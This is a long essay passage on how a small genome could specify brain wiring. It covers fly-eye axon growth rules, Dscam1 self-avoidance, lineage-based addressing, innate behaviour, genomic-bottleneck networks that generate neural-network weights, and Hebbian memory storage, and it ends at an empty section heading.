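The map from the eye to the brain is the best-known example. In the 1940s, Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of newts and turned their eyes upside down. The nerves grew back to their original targets, and the newts behaved from then on as though the world were upside down. Sperry proposed that chemical labels guided the axons. Researchers later found that proteins called ephrins provide much of this guidance. Ephrins form a gradient across the target region, and axons from different parts of the retina carry different numbers of receptors for them. An axon with many receptors stops where ephrins are scarce, while one with few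 can grow further. The two gradients, one of ephrins and one of receptors, can therefore order a whole row of axons without a separate label for each. They position each axon only roughly, and other processes have to refine the map.

Repetition also saves a great deal of information. *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior* describes how the first visual region of a fly's brain repeats a column of target neurons for every facet of the eye. One set of instructions can serve for all 800 or so columns.

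Repeated parts need to be spaced out, and cells can do this by *lateral inhibition*, in which each cell suppresses its neighbours. Two neighbouring cells may start out the same, each sending a signal that weakens the other's. A small random difference then makes one cell's signal slightly stronger. That cell suppresses its neighbour more, which weakens the neighbour's signal further, and the difference grows until the two cells have become different types. Nobody can predict which cell will end up suppressing the other, but exactly one always does. Hassan and Hiesinger report that axons in the fly's brain use the same method to keep a certain average distance apart, although nothing fixes the exact number of axons or their positions.

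A neuron's own branches also tend to repel one another, so they spread out and cover an area. This is called *self-avoidance*.

The last step, forming synapses, is surprisingly unselective. Neurons that grow into the wrong region generally form synapses there anyway, and a neuron grown alone in a dish will form synapses with itself. Earlier steps therefore have to ensure that most of the available partners are suitable. For example, Kulkarni, Ertekin and colleagues (2016), in *Birth order dependent growth cone segregation determines synaptic layer identity*, found that growth cones in the fly's visual system take up different positions before they form synapses, according to the order in which their cells were born. These positions affect which layer they connect to.

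Hassan and Hiesinger use a thought experiment to show how little the earlier steps might need. In it, axons grow into a region from one side and *dendrites*, the branches through which neurons receive signals, grow in from the other. A synapse forms wherever an axon touches a dendrite. An axon stops growing in any direction where it meets another axon, which keeps each axon in its own column. Axons and dendrites also stop when they meet each other, so they touch only in a thin layer. These two rules place every synapse in a particular column and layer, even though no molecule labels the column or the layer.

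They also cite the 2009 case of a child born without the right half of her brain. Each half normally receives signals about only one side of the visual field, but her left half had developed maps of both sides, and her vision was nearly normal. If axons grew to fixed addresses, many of hers would have had no target, whereas axons that follow local rules can use whatever tissue is there.

### Three rules in the fly's eye

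The most complete example of such rules comes from the fruit fly. Its eye has about 800 facets, each with a lens. Beneath each lens, six light-sensitive cells point in slightly different directions, and two more connect elsewhere in the brain. Light from any one point in the scene reaches one of the six cells under each of six different lenses. The brain combines these six signals, which makes the eye more sensitive without blurring the image.

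To make this possible, the six axons from each facet have to separate and grow to six different targets, and each target has to receive the right six axons from six different facets. About 4,800 axons do this at the same time in a crowded sheet of tissue, and they rarely reach the wrong target.

Langen, Agi and colleagues (2015), in *The Developmental Rules of Neural Superposition in Drosophila*, filmed the growth cones through the eyes of living pupae and built a computer model from their measurements. They found that three rules were enough to produce the wiring:

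1. The axons from each facet arrive together, and each growth cone anchors one end, its "heel", where it lands. The heels stay in place and form a regular grid around the targets.
2. The other end of the growth cone, its "front", grows away from the heel at an angle and speed that depend on which of the six types of cell it belongs to.
3. The front stops when it overlaps with the fronts of other axons that are converging on the same target.

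The third rule, for when a front should stop, took the most work to establish. The model worked much more reliably when a front stopped only on meeting four or five others than when it stopped on first touching a target neuron. Under the simpler rule, the longest axons stopped too early, because they pass over wrong targets on the way to the right one, unless each front sensed an area much smaller than the growth cone. Stopping only where several fronts met worked almost as well without any signal from the target, because the grid brings the right fronts together only in the right places.

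The eye also provides a natural test of this rule. The wiring in its upper half mirrors the wiring in its lower half, and some targets along the equator, where the halves meet, receive seven or eight axons instead of six. If fronts stop partly because they sense one another, these extra axons should sometimes make a front stop too soon. By the early 1970s, Ian Meinertzhagen and Adrian Horridge had traced about 1,200 axons in the blowfly, which has the same kind of eye. Away from the equator, none had reached a wrong target. At the equator, Meinertzhagen found 17 errors, and in every case the axon had grown in the right direction but stopped too soon.

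The model also explains why the six axons always sit in the same order around their target, which had puzzled researchers for more than 40 years. The order seems to make no difference, since all six axons carry the same information to the same cells. In the model, the order is a side effect of the way the fronts meet.

These rules are much shorter than a list. Naming one of 800 targets takes 9.6 bits, so a list for 4,800 axons would take about 46,000 bits, or nearly six kilobytes. An angle, a speed and a starting time for each of the six cell types would fit in 18 bytes. The fly also needs instructions for making the molecules that carry out the rules, though it uses many of them elsewhere in its body. More importantly, an eye with ten times as many facets could use the same three rules, but would need a list more than ten times as long.

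Steven Altschuler, one of the senior researchers, says in an interview with Weiler (2015), in *Three Simple Rules Govern Complex Brain Circuit in Fly*, that the wiring is complex and that the molecular and genetic instructions behind it are almost as complex. The simple description lies somewhere between the two. The number of rules is therefore a poor guide to how much DNA it takes to carry them out.

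The model started with the grid of heels already in place and took its angles from measurements or geometry, so it does not explain how either develops. Langen and colleagues don't know how the grid becomes so precise, or which molecules make the fronts stop.

Ji, Wu and Altschuler (2021), in *Analysis of growth cone extension in standardized coordinates highlights self-organization rules*, later tested the second rule by changing the types of cells. They used two of the six types, R3 and R4, which start growing at mirror-image angles but at different speeds. When they turned the R3 cell into a second R4, both cells grew to the usual R4 target in 48 of 49 facets. When they instead turned the R4 cell into a second R3, the converted cell in 15 of 36 facets grew to a mirror image of the usual R3 target, where neither cell would normally go.

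A cell's type seems to set the speed of its growth, while its position among its neighbours helps to set the direction. If type alone determined the target, both R3 cells should have gone to the same place, but they went to different ones. Ji and colleagues tested whether equal repulsion from each neighbour could explain the direction, and it did not fit their measurements. A model in which two of the neighbours repel more strongly than the rest fit better.

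### A gene with 38,016 variants

The fruit fly gene *Dscam1* contains 95 alternative segments in groups of 12, 48, 33 and 2, and a cell uses one segment from each group whenever it makes the protein. This allows 12 × 48 × 33 × 2 = 38,016 different proteins, more than twice as many as the fly has genes. For a while, this seemed to be the address system neuroscientists had been hoping for, with each variant marking a particular kind of connection.

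But each neuron's selection of variants turned out to be unpredictable, so the variants would be useless as fixed addresses. Their main purpose is self-avoidance. A Dscam1 protein on one branch binds almost exclusively to the same variant on another branch, and this makes the branches separate. All the branches of a neuron carry the same small set of variants, so they repel one another. Branches of different neurons usually carry different sets and can cross freely. Hassan and Hiesinger compare the variants to the random codes in garage-door remotes, which work as long as your neighbour is unlikely to have the same one.

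Neurons need many possible variants so that two of them rarely make the same one. The group of two does not affect binding, so there are 19,008 variants that neurons can tell apart. Suppose each neuron makes 15 of these at random, with all equally likely. Two neurons will then share 15 × 15 ÷ 19,008 = 0.012 variants on average, so only about one pair in 85 will have any in common. If there were only 100 variants, more than nine pairs in ten would share at least one. Real neurons make some variants more often than others, which raises the overlap somewhat. When researchers made different neurons produce the same variant, those neurons began to avoid each other as well.

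Picking variants at random greatly reduces the information the genome has to contain. At 15 variants per neuron, listing the variants in every neuron of a fly's brain would take about four megabytes. A full description of the fly would have to include that list, but the genome only has to contain the 95 segments and a way to pick among them. Vertebrates do something similar with a different family of proteins, the protocadherins.

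### Family trees as maps

Self-avoidance spreads out a neuron's branches but does not help an axon reach a distant part of the brain. Kerstjens, Michel and Douglas (2022), in *Constructive connectomics*, suggest that axons navigate long distances by using the family relationships between cells.

Their proposal depends on two assumptions about cell division. The first is that the two daughters of a cell use their genes in much the same way as their parent did. We can write a cell's pattern of gene activity as a list of numbers, *c*, one for each gene. A daughter's pattern is then

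*c*(daughter) = *c*(parent) + *δ*,

where *δ* is a fairly small change. A neuron's pattern is therefore the pattern of the first cell plus all the changes along its line of descent, and close relatives share most of those changes. The second assumption is that daughters usually stay near each other. Together, these assumptions divide the brain into regions within regions, rather as a country is divided into provinces and towns. The cells in each region carry traces of the gene activity of their common ancestor.

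An axon could use these traces as signposts. Its growth cone would first move towards cells that resemble a recent ancestor of its neuron, then an older ancestor, and so on up the family tree. It would then follow another branch down until it reached its target. The axon would split where two directions both improved the match. The genome would not have to store the route, because the axon's cell already contains the genetic program that produced the tree.

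Picking out one of the brain's 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, as in the wiring list. Producing that many cells from one also takes about 36 rounds of division, if every cell divides each time. The numbers agree because each division splits a family in two, just as each bit halves the number of candidates. Real family trees are less regular, but a cell's place in the tree can still serve as its address. Cells acquire these addresses by dividing, so the genome could avoid specifying each one. This would answer Hassan and Hiesinger's objection that a system of addresses is as hard to explain as the wiring.

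Kerstjens and colleagues looked for evidence in the Allen Institute for Brain Science's maps of gene activity in mouse brains, which cover about 2,000 genes from the eleventh day of gestation to eight weeks after birth. They sorted small blocks of brain tissue into two groups by gene activity, ignoring where the blocks came from, then split each group again, and so on. The groups still formed continuous regions nested inside one another. This pattern disappeared when they shuffled the data. Even random sets of about 50 genes reproduced much of the pattern.

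They then simulated axons that followed their rule through the mouse data. Some ended about 10 millimetres from where they started, a long way in a mouse brain, and adding noise did not change their routes much. The axons' connections also roughly matched known anatomical regions. In the shuffled data, the axons hardly left their starting points.

This shows that cell division could provide a system of addresses that needs little genetic information, but it is weaker evidence that mice use one. The team inferred the family tree from gene activity instead of observing cells divide. Chemicals that spread through tissue would also make neighbouring cells similar, so ancestry may not be the only cause of the nested regions. The proposal requires growth cones to return to the gene activity of their ancestors, and Kerstjens and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied systematically whether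 they do. The simulation used the brain of a four-week-old mouse, whose main pathways had formed long before. The team did not compare the results with a measured connectome.

### Chance and activity before experience

Rules of this kind leave many details to chance. Purkinje cells, large neurons at the back of the brain, have elaborate branches that differ even between genetically identical animals. Hassan and Hiesinger still count the branches as genetically encoded, because the surroundings provide no instructions for a particular pattern. The branches only need to cover the right area.

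Some chance differences do affect behaviour. In 2020, Gerit Linneweber and colleagues, including Hassan and Hiesinger, studied how directly fruit flies walk towards an object they can see. Individual flies differed consistently, even when they were nearly identical genetically and raised in the same conditions. How directly a fly walked was related to how differently one group of visual neurons had grown on the two sides of its brain.

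Chance can also help build the wiring. Carla Shatz and colleagues discovered that bursts of electrical activity sweep across a ferret's retina before it can respond to light. The waves vary, but neighbouring cells in one eye tend to fire together, while cells in different eyes usually fire at different times. Synapses that are active at the same time as the receiving neuron become stronger, and others weaken. Each neuron in the relay station between the eyes and the cortex gradually comes to receive signals from only one eye, and the neurons for each eye form separate layers. The genome has to provide cells that produce waves and synapses that respond to their timing, but it does not have to specify the path of any wave or which synapses will survive.

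*Modeling Development in Retinal Afferents* describes a simulation in which waves of neural activity and chemical gradients together influence how axons and synapses grow and retract. The simulation produces an orderly map of the retina with separate areas for the two eyes. It also accounts for the disordered maps that develop when animals have too much or too little of the guidance molecules. By contrast, the fly's visual system makes its initial connections without neural activity, according to *Structural aspects of plasticity in the nervous system of Drosophila*.

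In 2000, Matthijs Verhage and colleagues reported a more drastic test in mice. They removed the gene for Munc18-1, a protein that neurons need to release neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across most synapses. The mice developed brains with normal layers and fibre pathways, and synapses that looked normal under a microscope. Large numbers of neurons then died, and the mice did not survive birth. A mouse can therefore assemble the main structures of its brain without this kind of signalling, but can't maintain them.

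The experiment does not show that retinal waves are unnecessary. A mouse forms most of the synapses in its cortex after birth, and these mice never reached the stage when activity has much of its effect. Synapses can also look normal but connect the wrong cells, and the researchers had no list of individual connections to check.

### Is there a shortcut from genome to brain?

Peter Robin Hiesinger, who helped to lead the fly study, argues more broadly in his book *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021) that the only way to get from a genome to the brain it produces is to run the process of growth. That process takes time and energy as well as genes. Each step creates the conditions for the next, so no one could read the final wiring directly from the genome.

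One of his examples is Rule 110, a simple program that works on a row of black and white squares. Each square's colour in the next row depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations, and the rule gives a new colour for each, so eight bits specify it completely. Yet it can produce very intricate patterns. Matthew Cook proved that, with a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Therefore, no general method can predict its long-term behaviour from every starting row, and in many cases we can only find out by running it.

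Good evidence supports part of Hiesinger's thesis. Nobody can read a wiring diagram directly from a DNA sequence, and some features of a brain make sense only if we know how it grew. For example, the order of the axons around their targets in the fly's brain has no known function and seems to be a by-product of growth.

The claim that there is no shortcut is much harder to support. The fly's eye counts against it to some extent, because "connect the cells that look at the same point" describes most of the wiring without mentioning growth. The computer model also takes a shortcut by treating growth cones as moving discs and leaving out their molecules. And the result of a simple repeated rule can sometimes be predicted without running it. If every cell divides at each step, starting from one cell, we can calculate that there will be 2³⁶ cells after 36 steps without simulating the divisions.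 Brain development might be more like Rule 110 than like doubling, but no one has proved it.

We can also predict a lot about a human brain before it grows, such as that its cortex will have six layers. But we know this from seeing other human brains, not from working it out from DNA. If biologists had the genome of an unknown animal with no close relatives, they might well have to grow the animal or simulate its growth in detail to learn how its brain was wired. Hiesinger's thesis is most plausible in cases like this. The DNA counterexample only requires short instructions to produce wiring that would take a long time to list, so it does not depend on whether there is a quicker way to predict the result.

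### Circuits without a known rule

Some circuits seem to depend on matching molecules more than on general rules. Hassan and Hiesinger give two examples. In the vertebrate retina, particular receptors appear to define particular layers. In the part of the fly's brain that handles smell, proteins called teneurins help match certain pairs of neurons. Hassan and Hiesinger point out that the teneurins act late, when a neuron has only a few possible partners left. Matching could therefore be the final step in a longer process that mostly follows simpler rules.

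The best-understood circuits are also unusually regular. Researchers chose the fly's eye partly because it repeats the same pattern hundreds of times and forms in nearly the same way in every fly. Simple rules may therefore explain less about other circuits than they do about this one. Hassan and Hiesinger speculate that less repetitive parts of the brain form where several sets of rules overlap, but they do not identify the rules. Altschuler told Weiler that it is "not obvious" that every biological system has a simple underlying explanation.

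No one has found rules that produce the detailed wiring of the human cortex, or even of much smaller nervous systems. Since 1986, biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but they still cannot derive it from rules of growth.

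## Can compact wiring rules produce useful behaviour before learning?

The fly's eye shows that a few rules can sort thousands of axons, but its wiring is one small pattern repeated about 800 times. Many animals have abilities that seem to need less regular wiring. A young spider can build a web without having seen one, and a rat that has never met a fox fears its smell. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the simple rules in most models of development produce repeated modules, which cannot by themselves encode such specialised knowledge.

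Biologists call behaviour *innate* if an animal can perform it with little or no learning. Innate skills depend on wiring that is already there, so a defender of the intelligence claim can't attribute them to the animal's experience instead of its DNA. But they are harder to explain, because the wiring rules have to produce a brain that can do something in particular. If brains began with random connections and acquired every skill through practice, the genome would only need instructions for random wiring and for learning.

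### Skills that need no practice

Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour is innate. Engineers train artificial networks on enormous numbers of examples that people have labelled, and young animals get nothing like this. Zador thinks animals manage mostly because they are born with highly structured brains, which leave them less to learn and help them learn the rest quickly. Many researchers concluded instead that animals must have much better ways of learning. Zador notes that a colt can walk within hours of birth and a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months.

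Breeding experiments provide better evidence than the squirrel, which has months to practise. Oldfield mice dig burrows with a long entrance tunnel and a second tunnel for escape, while closely related deer mice dig a short entrance tunnel and no escape tunnel. Both do this even if they grew up in laboratory cages and have never dug before. In 2013, Jesse Weber, Brant Peterson and Hopi Hoekstra crossed the two species and traced the difference in entrance tunnel length to at least three regions of the genome, and the escape tunnel to one.

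Both species already know how to dig, and these regions change how they do it. The regions don't contain a plan of a burrow, just as *eyeless* doesn't contain a plan of an eye. But the experiment shows that a small difference in DNA can make a specific and useful difference to what an animal does without practice.

Shuvaev and colleagues use a simple model to explain why natural selection would favour innate skills. If *p*(*t*) is the chance that an animal is still alive at time *t*, and *c*(*t*) is how often it performs some task correctly, then

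*p*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t*) × [1 − *α*(1 − *c*(*t*))],

where *α* is the risk of dying from a mistake. Suppose *α* is 0.1. An animal that is right 94% of the time from birth has a 94% chance of surviving ten steps, while one that is right 10% of the time and has not yet learned anything has a 39% chance. In their simulation, animals with the innate skill replaced the others within several dozen generations. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot explain why many mammals are helpless for so long after birth.

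### Generating a large network from a small one

An *artificial neural network* is a program made of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs a task well, so the weights store its skill. A complete list of the weights corresponds roughly to the brain's wiring list.

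Shuvaev and colleagues looked for networks whose weights a much smaller network could generate. They call the small one the genomic network. Their first task was to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images that are 28 pixels wide and 28 high. The large network has an input unit for each of the 784 pixels, 800 units in the middle and ten outputs, one for each digit. This comes to 636,010 adjustable numbers, or *parameters*. The method works like this:

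1. Give each unit in the large network a label of ten binary digits. The labels of the input units record where their pixels are in the image, and the labels of the middle units are simply numbers from 1 to 800.
2. Train the large network briefly on the task, using 10,000 images.
3. Train the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights. Its input is the labels of two units, and its output is the weight of the connection between them.
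4. Run the genomic network on every pair of connected units to generate a complete new set of weights. Put these into the large network in place of the old ones, and return to step 2.

They repeated this cycle 500 times. To measure innate ability, they then tested the large network on new images, using the generated weights without further training.

The genomic network has too few parameters to memorise the weights, so it has to find patterns in them. Much of what the large network learned in step 2 is lost when its weights don't fit any pattern the genomic network can express. Over many cycles, the process favours weights that follow such a pattern and still do the job. Shuvaev and colleagues describe the goal as making

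*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + *γH*(*G*)

as small as possible. Here *E*₀(*G*) is the large network's error rate before any training of its own, *H*(*G*) is the amount of information in the genomic network *G*, and *γ* sets how much a longer genome counts against it. In practice, they chose a size for the genomic network and then reduced the error as far as they could.

### What the generated networks could do

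The table compares how well the large networks perform with generated weights and how well they perform after ordinary training. CIFAR-10 is a collection of colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats and airplanes, and BeamRider is a video game in which the player shoots down enemy ships.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | With generated weights | After ordinary training |
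|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| BeamRider | 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | close to full score | full score |

Guessing would give 10% on either set of images. The genomic network that reached 79% on the digits has only 613 parameters.

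Shuvaev and colleagues took the weights generated by the genomic network and shuffled them among the connections, to test whether their arrangement mattered or only their range. The network's accuracy on the digits dropped to 10%, so its initial skill depends on which weight goes where. The shuffled network still learned much faster than usual, which suggests that a good range of weights also helps.

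The BeamRider result is less impressive than it sounds because ordinary training only doubled the score of an untrained network, leaving little skill to preserve. The network controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, was harder to compress. Shuvaev and colleagues report excellent running at 4.9-fold compression and a modest decline beyond that. Surprisingly, animals with generated weights ran normally, while ordinary training often produced animals that tumbled or slid along on their backs, which earned about as much reward as running. When the researchers increased gravity by half, neither kind coped at first, but those with generated weights adapted faster.

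Zador and his colleagues had hoped that the generated weights would help more with related tasks, because a small genome might hold only the most useful patterns. In the simplest test, a network that began with weights generated for recognising digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that began with random weights. Compression did not speed up learning on the original CIFAR-10 task either. The network started at a higher level, then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that level by training.

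Transfer from the CIFAR-10 photographs to pictures of house numbers worked better. The generated weights helped as much as the full set of trained weights, although the genomic networks had 92 times fewer parameters. When the researchers transferred only the first two of the nine layers, which respond to simple features of an image, the generated weights helped more than the trained weights. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning. So a compact rule can capture features that are useful across tasks, but it can also store a skill that helps with one task and interferes with learning another.

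### How much of the compression comes from the task?

A compression ratio depends on how wasteful the original network was. Engineers can often delete 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss, as Shuvaev and colleagues note. Recognising handwritten digits is also an easy task. The simplest possible network for it connects the 784 pixels directly to the ten outputs, using just 7,840 weights. In *Complex computation from developmental priors*, Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) report that this network gets 93% of digits right after training. The genomic network that reached 94% has 1,973 parameters, so its compression is fourfold relative to the simplest network, instead of 322-fold.

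The experiment still shows that a genomic network can generate a working network hundreds of times its own size, but most of that ratio reflects the size of the network that Shuvaev and colleagues chose to compress. Similarly, nobody knows how small a nervous system could be and still do what a human brain does, so part of the gap between the wiring list and the genome may come from connections that a more efficient brain wouldn't need.

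Barabási and colleagues used a rule that is closer to biology. Each neuron has a list of how active its genes are, and a separate table gives the effect of every pair of genes on a connection. The weights are then

*W* = *X*ᵢ*OX*ₒᵀ,

where *X*ᵢ and *X*ₒ hold the gene activity of the input and output neurons, and *O* is the table of interactions. (The ᵀ means that the rows and columns of *X*ₒ change places so that the multiplication works.) For example, if a gene in one neuron attracts a gene in another, the connection between two neurons that use them will be strong. Training changes the genes' activity and interactions, and never changes a weight directly.

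In its basic form, this rule hardly compresses the weights, because it stores the activity of every gene in every neuron separately. With one gene, the simple digit network gets nearly 25% of digits right. It needs five genes to pass 80%, which takes half as many parameters as listing the weights, and nine to match the full 93%, which takes 90% as many.

Barabási and colleagues then placed the neurons on a grid and made each gene most active at one point, with its activity fading smoothly with distance. Three numbers then describe a gene's activity across a whole layer, however many neurons it contains. This version passed 80% with less than 2% of the simple network's parameters. For a larger network with about 620,000 weights, it passed 80% with roughly 160 parameters, about 4,000-fold compression. Chemical gradients in a real embryo save information in a similar way.

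However, the team also tried a scheme with no biology in it, multiplying a fixed table of random numbers by a small table that training could adjust. The random table takes almost no space to store, since a short program can generate it again from the same starting number. On the larger network, this scheme did about as well as the genes with the same number of parameters. The genes did better only on the simple network, and only when there were very few parameters. The result for the larger network therefore shows that recognising digits takes little information, but gives no reason to think gene-like rules are an especially good way to store it.

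### Reusing parts, and the cost of labels

Repetition can reduce the information needed to specify a network that performs tasks, as it does in the fly's eye. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, built networks from identical modules of 20 to 80 neurons. The networks read a stream of ones and zeros. In one task, they had to report whether the last two digits contained an odd number of ones, then do the same for the last three digits, and so on. In the other, they had to compare the newest digit with earlier digits. The researchers added another copy of the module for each harder version of a task.

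Linking one 80-neuron module to the next takes 6,400 weights, so training the weights directly adds 6,400 parameters for each new module. Hamidi and colleagues instead trained a small network to generate all the links, and its size stayed nearly constant as the chain of modules grew. The generated links were so regular that combining three to seven basic patterns could reproduce the weights between two modules with 90% accuracy, whereas a random table for 80 neurons would need about 40 patterns. Networks with generated links were also more robust to random changes in their weights, as long as the modules were small.

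These networks do not have innate skills in the way the digit networks do. Hamidi and colleagues trained the inside of the first module directly before copying it, and they kept training the connections that read out each answer. The tasks also suit repetition unusually well. Anyone who knows whether the last nine digits contained an odd number of ones needs only one more digit to answer for ten, so each module can do nearly the same job as the one before.

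The generator also has to learn a short list of numbers for each neuron position in a module. This is feasible for 80 neurons, but a genome could not store such lists for a human brain with no repeated structure. Even one byte for each of 86 billion neurons would take 86 gigabytes, more than 100 times what the genome can hold. The binary labels that Shuvaev and colleagues use don't need this storage because a simple count can produce them. A brain would need an equally simple source of labels, such as a cell's position or its place in the tree of cell divisions.

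### Could evolution find such rules?

In the method of Shuvaev and colleagues, what the large network learns goes back into the genomic network. This resembles Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Changes to an animal's synapses don't rewrite its genes, and Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their method is unrealistic. They also train both networks with *gradients*, which are calculations of how each parameter should change to reduce the error, whereas natural selection involves no such calculation.

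Shuvaev and colleagues reply that the outcome can be similar. If learning a skill quickly helps animals survive, selection will favour those that start out with part of it, and over many generations the skill may become innate. Biologists call this the *Baldwin effect*. The effect makes their shortcut more reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it.

Despite this objection, one example is enough to show that a short rule for a working network exists, however the researchers found it. Their search method matters only if we want to know whether natural selection could have found such a rule.

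In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026) searched for rules by selection instead. Each rule is a small network that takes the positions of two neurons and the animal's age, and returns the strength of the connection between the neurons. An evolutionary program varied these rules over 200 generations, favouring those whose simulated animals performed best. The two tasks were following moving stripes, as young fish do, and swimming towards a light. The animals did not learn during their lives, so all their skill came from the rule.

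The simulated brains also grew. In one design, the number of neurons between the senses and the muscles rose from 80 to 164, and in another from 20 to 296. Rules selected at one age usually failed at other ages, but selecting for performance at three ages was often enough to produce good behaviour throughout growth, including at ages the program had never tested. Successful rules produced quite different wiring, which supports the earlier point that many wirings can be acceptable. Some brains lost connections as they grew, others stayed densely connected, and some hardly used the neurons that appeared later.

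So selection can find compact rules for innate behaviour without gradients or inherited learning, at least in brains of a few hundred neurons. But Fehrman and colleagues made the search much easier by deciding in advance where each neuron would sit, when it would appear and which regions could connect. Evolution had to find only the connections within those limits.

### Tests with wiring from real animals

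All these networks are artificial, and specific wiring may not matter as much in a real brain. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 172,433 cells from a map of one adult fly's brain and nerve cord. It used the measured connections and took every other setting unchanged from an earlier model. The researchers put the network in a simulated body and released it in nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour. The simulated fly reached 95% of them. When the researchers rewired the network at random, keeping the number and type of each neuron's connections, it reached only 18%.

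The researchers had supplied much of the steering, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that the wiring itself contains the skill. A rule they wrote by hand compares the odour on the fly's left and right and calculates the turn. The network contributes a single number, which sets how strongly the fly approaches or avoids the smell. This number normally comes from a region called the mushroom body. When Minnick and colleagues fixed it at a near-normal value, flies without a mushroom body went from finding none of three odour sources to finding all three, and rewired flies went from finding 0.10 on average to 2.55. In this test, then, the real wiring did little more than make the fly approach the smell.

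The tests outside the body are more convincing because they do not use the steering rule. In one, the researchers activated neurons that detect an object rushing towards the fly. This excited the giant fibre, the neuron that triggers an escape jump, but not in the rewired network. Of 15 such pathways, seven behaved as they do in living flies and stopped working after rewiring. Some of the others probably failed because the map leaves out the brain's background activity and the electrical junctions between neurons. The mapped fly was an adult, so experience may have altered some of its connections, and the study doesn't address how the genome produced them.

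A network grown by realistic rules does not necessarily have a useful skill before it learns. Zhou (2026), in *Structure as Computation*, simulated the growth of brain tissue from a single stem cell, using rules for gene activity taken from mouse data. The simulation produced 5,000 cells, of which 85 became mature neurons, with 200,400 synapses between them. On handwritten digits, this network did no better than guessing before training, but exceeded 90% accuracy after one pass through the images. We should expect the initial failure, because nothing had selected the growth rules for reading digits. The later success is weak evidence that the grown structure is special, since the simplest digit network also learns to get 93% right.

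Researchers have also tried to work backwards from a real brain's wiring to a program that could grow it. They trained a grid of simulated cells, each responding only to its neighbours, to reproduce measurements of where axons run in the mouse brain. This model did better than a simple linear formula only when they kept it small. The researchers suggest this may mean compact programs are closer to how brains develop, but small models often do better because they are less likely to fit accidents in the data. Reproducing the routes of axons is also much less than producing a brain that can do something.

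### From a thousandfold to 590,000-fold

The human wiring list is about 590,000 times the capacity of the genome, while the best ratios in these experiments are a few thousand. This gap is less damaging than it looks, because enlarging the large network can raise the ratio. In the scheme of Shuvaev and colleagues, doubling the number of neurons adds one binary digit to each label. Labels for 86 billion neurons would need 37 digits instead of ten, so the genomic network's input would grow less than fourfold.

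This only shows that a small network *can* generate weights for something the size of a brain, not that the result would be useful. Nobody has tried the experiment at anything like that scale. Shuvaev and colleagues also assume the arrangement of layers in the large network and don't count it in their ratios. For CIFAR-10, the layers already apply the same small filters across the whole picture, a design engineers chose because it suits images. A genome would have to specify the brain's equivalent of that design.

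The absolute size of the genome may be a better guide than the ratio. If only 8.2% of the genome matters, that part can hold about 63 megabytes, or some 31 million parameters at two bytes each, roughly 16,000 times as many as in the genomic network that got 94% of the digits right. This comparison overstates the space available for skills, because the genome also has to build the rest of the body and probably doesn't store information as efficiently as a computer file. Still, the genome seems to have room for many skills that take as little information to specify as reading digits. Building a web presumably takes much more, but no one has measured how many bits.

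## How much does experience add?

People learn the words of a language and the way home from school. Their brains store this information, but their genomes don't contain it, so part of what an adult's brain contains comes from experience. The DNA counterexample compares the genome with an adult brain, and so wrongly includes learned information in what the genome produced. How much this matters depends on how experience changes the brain and how many bits it supplies.

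### A short rule can store a lot

In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when one repeatedly helps make the other fire. People now usually shorten this to "cells that fire together, wire together". In *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, Brown (2020) thinks Hebb's idea of the cell assembly may be more important than this rule. A cell assembly is a group of neurons so strongly connected that activity in some of them sets off the rest.

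In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield described a simple network that stores memories in this way. Write *x*ᵢ = 1 if neuron *i* is active and *x*ᵢ = −1 if it is silent. To store a pattern of activity, change the strength of the connection between every pair of neurons by

Δ*w*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ.

When the network stores a pattern, the connection between two neurons gets stronger if they are in the same state and weaker if they are not. To recall the pattern, the network starts in a damaged version of it. Each neuron adds up the signals from the others, multiplied by the strengths of the connections, and becomes active if the total is positive. The stored pattern pushes every neuron towards its correct state, while the other patterns in the network push in different directions and mostly cancel out.

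Physicists later calculated that such a network can hold about 0.14 random patterns per neuron before recall breaks down. A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore store about 140 patterns of 1,000 bits each, or 140,000 bits, and recall them with a few errors. A network of 10,000 neurons can store about 14 million bits using the same one-line rule.

The rule for Hopfield's network does not determine which bits the network stores. They could be records of coin tosses, which nobody could work out from the rule. The network therefore stores complexity without generating it, whereas Rule 110 generates intricate patterns entirely from eight bits and a starting row.

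The same kind of rule can also build useful circuits. Stanford's *Learning*, a page by a group that makes brain-like computer chips, describes models in which neurons that fire together wire together. Combining inputs from light-sensitive and dark-sensitive cells in this way produces cells that respond to lines at a particular angle, and combining inputs from the two eyes produces cells that respond to depth. The page misleadingly describes learning as starting once neural circuits have "exhausted" the information in the genome. The genome supplies the learning rule and the rough wiring that the rule adjusts, so it continues to influence learning.

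Biologists are not certain that synapses hold lasting memories. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, gives reasons for doubt. Two neurons must fire within about 60 milliseconds of each other to change a synapse, but animals can learn to connect events that are hours apart. Most of the tiny spines that carry synapses in the hippocampus last only about two weeks, while some memories last a lifetime. Cook speculates that neurons store memories in patterns of gene activity instead. If so, the wiring list leaves out much of what a person has learned, but the person still learned it from outside.

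### Kittens with one eye closed

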